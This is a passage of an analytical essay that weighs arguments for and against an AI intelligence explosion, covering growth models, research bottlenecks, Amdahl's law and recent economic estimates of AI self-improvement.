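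LeCun's views on danger don't depend on that complaint. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. His reason in the 2025 podcast was that an intelligent system won't necessarily want to dominate anyone. This claim about motives could be true or false whether or not intelligence is general.

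### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against ranking minds. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. But they keep the concept of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They treat it as a matter of degree, with a very large number of dimensions.

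In their view, any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. One plausible formula might give a machine 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give it a very different score. This is true when each of two minds is better than the other at something. But Felten's point still applies when a machine is better than us at everything, because any formula that raises the score for greater ability will then rank it above us.

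They also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. This is the weakest part of their case, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor *g* is based on these correlations, and they mean that a single score loses less information than the paper suggests, at least for humans.

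The paper is much better on what we can learn from mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-recognition program will confidently misidentify what it shows. Critics have taken such failures as proof that these programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also misjudge optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. We can therefore infer little about a machine's other abilities from a strange error, and we can't infer much from a high score on an IQ test either.

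Sceptics therefore can't dismiss a powerful system because it fails at something a child can do, and believers can't infer from one brilliant performance that a system is brilliant at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that AI may never pass through a recognisably human stage, so anyone waiting for that stage as a signal might be unprepared.

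Some later advocates think a general superintelligence is much less likely than a machine with superhuman strengths and some serious weaknesses. They argue that machines are built so differently from us that we will probably stay ahead at something. Suppose there are 300 kinds of intellectual task, and a machine has an independent 99 per cent chance of outperforming us at each one. It would outperform us at all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. But on average it would lose at only three, which surely counts as winning at virtually all of them. A few remaining human strengths would not rule out superintelligence, and they might help us no more than a good memory for digits helps Russell's chimpanzees.

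### Two claims that come apart

The table compares these three versions with the boldest claims of 2017 and the doubts about superintelligence those claims were meant to support.

| Version | Is "smarter than humans" meaningless? | Is there no general intelligence? | Is superintelligence unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective | No, we can define it | Expects general AI at human level | Impossible |
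| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, machines should surpass us | None, even in humans | No, something close to it is the goal |
| *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* | Only as a ranking on a single scale | It exists, as a matter of degree | Less likely than a machine with uneven abilities |

None of the later advocates defends Kelly's claim that a machine smarter than humans is a meaningless idea. Only LeCun and his co-authors still claim, as Chollet did, that general intelligence doesn't exist, and they want to build machines that surpass us anyway. Hoel holds nearly the opposite views, since he expects general AI but thinks superintelligence is impossible. In 2017, Kelly and Chollet gave the nonexistence of general intelligence as the reason to doubt superintelligence. LeCun and his co-authors accept that premise but not the conclusion, and Hoel's doubt now depends on a limit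 just above human ability, for which he has no evidence.

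## Do bottlenecks stop AI from speeding up its own development?

Sceptics have better evidence for a limit on the speed of AI progress than Hoel had for a limit on AI's ability. Kelly and Chollet both argued in 2017 that bottlenecks would slow progress, and nobody disputes that bottlenecks exist. Whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research can't be sped up by machines, and on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

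### From a speed-up to a growth rate

Amdahl's law, which we used earlier to check Yudkowsky's guess about fast-thinking researchers, limits the overall speed-up to 1/*f* when a share *f* of the work can't go any faster. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, research could go at most ten times as fast, but that would still fit a decade of research into a year.

Amdahl's law compares two fixed speeds, whereas in an explosion the speed keeps rising. A simple model of that is

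d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*k*

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems, the left-hand side is how fast it is rising, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *k* determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year.

| *k* | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.0 |
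| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.0 | Infinite from year 10 |

Chollet's claim that progress is linear implies that *k* is 0, so better AI would not speed up AI research at all. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the world economy, which has grown by a fairly steady percentage, so its *k* is about 1. Good's intelligence explosion requires *k* above 1. No real process could keep *k* that high for ever, so the sceptics and their opponents disagree about how far AI would get before *k* fell.

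A permanent bottleneck makes *k* fall predictably. Suppose that AI speeds up nine-tenths of AI research in proportion to *A*, the last tenth never speeds up, and new ideas get neither easier nor harder to find. Then *k* starts at 0.9 and drops to about 0.47 when *A* reaches 10 and 0.08 when it reaches 100. Progress is nearly exponential at first and eventually becomes linear, as Chollet expected, but at ten times its original rate.

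### Is research becoming less productive?

Chollet's evidence for linear progress was a survey that Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen published in *The Atlantic* in 2018. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it covered major discoveries of the past 100 to 150 years. If progress were exponential, he said, the total significance of each year's discoveries would have risen exponentially, but the graph was flat "across physics, biology, medicine and so on".

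Collison and Nielsen asked scientists only which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. Ninety-three physicists judged 1,370 pairs, according to the method description quoted in Nanopolitan's *annals of ranking which decades* (2018). Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from one decade would be judged more important than one from another.

Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s most highly, and their ratings mostly declined after that, according to Clancy's *Science is getting harder*. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. The graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a Nobel Prize, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's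 *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018).

Another problem is that Chollet used the survey to measure the total significance of all discoveries in a period, but the Nobel committees award only one prize a year in each field. If the number of great discoveries doubled, the number of prizes would stay the same. Clancy has a partial answer. The number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the committees had more work to choose from and the winners should have become more impressive, but they don't seem to have.

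Clancy also looked at how recent the prize-winning work was. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the papers behind each year's awards were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 only close to 50 per cent were. That could mean recent discoveries are smaller, or that the committees are working through a backlog. Clancy concludes that a discovery of a given size now takes more effort, but he denies that science is running out of ideas. His conclusion supports Chollet's claim that science uses more and more resources to keep up its pace, but not his claim that the pace has been constant in every field.

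The best-known study of the question is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As *Is Science Slowing Down?* describes, the study compares the rate of progress with the number of researchers in fields that have an easy measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites the result for chips in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

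This result, which sceptics often cite, doesn't settle the question in their favour. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If chips did the research themselves, and a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much of it, research effort would grow much faster than the problems got harder, and progress would accelerate.

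This is not a forecast, because real chips don't design themselves and a chip factory takes years to build. But it shows that an explosion can happen even if ideas get much harder to find. Whether it does depends on the *return to research*, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the effort spent on it. If the technology supplies its own researchers, progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and gradually slows down when it is below 1.

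### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad has made the most thorough philosophical case that machine intelligence will grow too slowly for an explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level of it, so his case doesn't depend on Kelly's argument about the dimensions of intelligence or the theorem Chollet cites.

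He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

To support the first, he points out that many things grow at an accelerating rate for a while and then level off. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population that fit past growth well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites flatten out at around 11 billion. Believers therefore have to show that acceleration would continue through many rounds of improvement.

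Thorstad argues persuasively that Chalmers didn't establish his proportionality thesis. Chalmers's only example was the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability don't always rise together.

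His second reason is less persuasive. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and says that a different angler would face the same problem. That is true, but the catch also depends on how many people are fishing. If every improvement in AI let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, the number of researchers could grow faster than discoveries became harder to make, as in the imaginary case of the self-designing chips.

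The fifth reason matters more because it challenges my assumption in that example that twice the hardware does twice the research. Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each case, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear improvement.

Some of that contrast comes from the choice of units. Under the standard chess rating system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a good candidate. But that trend also depended on exponentially growing computing power, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the supply of chips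 stopped growing.

### Can better thinking replace more computing?

AI researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers and no extra chips, they might be waiting for the same computers. Or they might use those computers better, by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is more likely. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies reacted as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily use computing in place of researchers, it should buy a lot more computing per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the change in price should make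 little difference to that ratio.

The size of this reaction is called the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing leads a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher, so thought and computing are good substitutes. A software-only explosion is then possible, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

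Their second estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the first is based on raw computing power, which has become much cheaper, and the second on experiments nearly as large as the company's best AI models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown so much.

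The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that each company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would change little, because the method depends on changes over time. But if the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the model is supposed to measure.

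Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI would be no better than people at predicting how a large model will behave from experiments on small ones. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size are reliable, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. An AI that made these predictions better than people do could ease the bottleneck without new hardware, but some ideas may work only at full size.

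### Would the loop sustain itself?

In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked what would happen once AI did all the work of AI researchers. Its analysts Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and later Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated the return to research on software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a range of 1 to 4 for the first analysis, and a central estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the second. It also lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. These figures are too close to 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down, for anyone to say confidently which would happen.

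Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objected that the usual models treat researchers as interchangeable. Under those models, enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separated progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

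His model produces an explosion only if the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them both grow fast enough. If AI became ever more efficient at only half of the tasks, the half left to humans would limit the overall pace. If AI could do every task but never became more efficient, a fixed number of chips would support a fixed number of artificial researchers, who would find each discovery harder than the last.

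Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously only humans could do. The share of work left to humans, *f* in Amdahl's law, would then keep shrinking. If humans had to do 50 per cent of the work at first, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling, 8 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. The highest possible speed-up would rise from 2 times to about 5, 12 and then 30 times.

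This is the best answer so far to the idea of a permanent bottleneck, but Tadepalli makes the doubtful assumption that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real models have much more uneven abilities. If they kept failing at one essential kind of task, such as judging which research direction is promising, *f* would stop shrinking no matter how long their horizons became.

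Tadepalli's central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, and his estimate for efficiency is 1.07. His model requires a return above 1. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for his inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly describes the past. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it can't answer the question that Whitfill and Wu investigated.

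An "explosion" in Tadepalli's sense can start very gradually. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research ever done eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, so progress would accelerate, but people might not notice at first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is strong enough *today*. Their test comes down to the exponent *k* in the growth model. They call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates without any growth in the number of human researchers or chips, which requires *k* to be above 1. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their calculation has three steps:

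1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To pay for the next doubling at the same pace, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than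 ninefold gain.

The result could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues used a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain. If we change only that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they found. The productivity gain per point may also have increased recently, which the 9 per cent average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have raised productivity by about 19 per cent.

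Other corrections make the loop look weaker. Staff are only one input to research, and an older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If we weight the fourfold gain by that share, total research effort rises by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. I think that is reasonable, but the inputs are so uncertain that it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

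They also explain why the loop might soon stop even if it became self-sustaining. Suppose that training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. They call the result a growth spurt. Some algorithms may also work only at a large scale, in which case a laboratory would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

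*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the model between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. If each new AI model took six months to train and put to work, and was twice as capable as the last, capability could grow at most fourfold a year, however quickly the researchers thought.

One correction counts against the sceptics, though. Estimates of a software-only explosion hold the number of chips fixed, but companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Adding chips is slower than improving software because it involves factories and power stations, and it can also meet political opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least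 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have published several figures on how much AI helps with their research, but most don't measure how much faster AI is improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is evidence of a big change in how they work, but progress hasn't necessarily sped up by the same factor.

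OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures an input to research. It suggests that OpenAI finds the models valuable, but it also means that the models are using chips that could have run experiments.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the quantity that matters for Amdahl's law. Tadepalli describes how it sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

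If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to supervise it. So automation can rise rapidly while research speeds up only modestly. But under Amdahl's law, most of the gain comes late. Going from 26 to 50 per cent automation raises the maximum speed-up from 1.35 times to 2, while going from 90 to 95 per cent raises it from 10 times to 20. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research before its progress accelerated dramatically, and that acceleration could then happen quickly.

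Self-reports are also unreliable. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times their usual productivity, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. The groups and models differed, so both results could be right. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to run randomised trials and publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models.

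### How much a speed limit leaves

The difference between an explosion and a gradual slowdown may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year. If *k* is 1.1, each later doubling comes a little sooner, and ability grows a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. If *k* is 0.9, each doubling takes a little longer, and the same growth takes about 14 years. The first case is an explosion and the second is what economists call fizzling out, but both would transform AI within a couple of decades. A slowdown would leave AI close to its present level only if *k* were much lower or fell soon.

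Thorstad's argument leaves the same gap. He argues that even rapid exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He may be right, but a twenty-year wait would hardly reassure someone who is worried about superintelligence. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly warned against the inference "bounded, therefore harmless", giving the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot for a fireproof suit to protect you.

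Kelly's attack on thinkism is stronger, because it was mainly about how soon a superintelligence could cure diseases or build fusion reactors. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can check the results. AI might therefore get much better at programming and mathematics while medical researchers still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

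Bottlenecks could delay superintelligence or limit what it achieves in its first years, but they can't make the idea incoherent. A sceptic can rely on them without claiming that it is, as Thorstad does. If sceptics can identify an essential part of AI research that machines can't speed up, they will have a good argument against a fast explosion. They have several plausible candidates, of which computing power for experiments is probably the strongest, but nobody has measured how much any of them would slow AI down.
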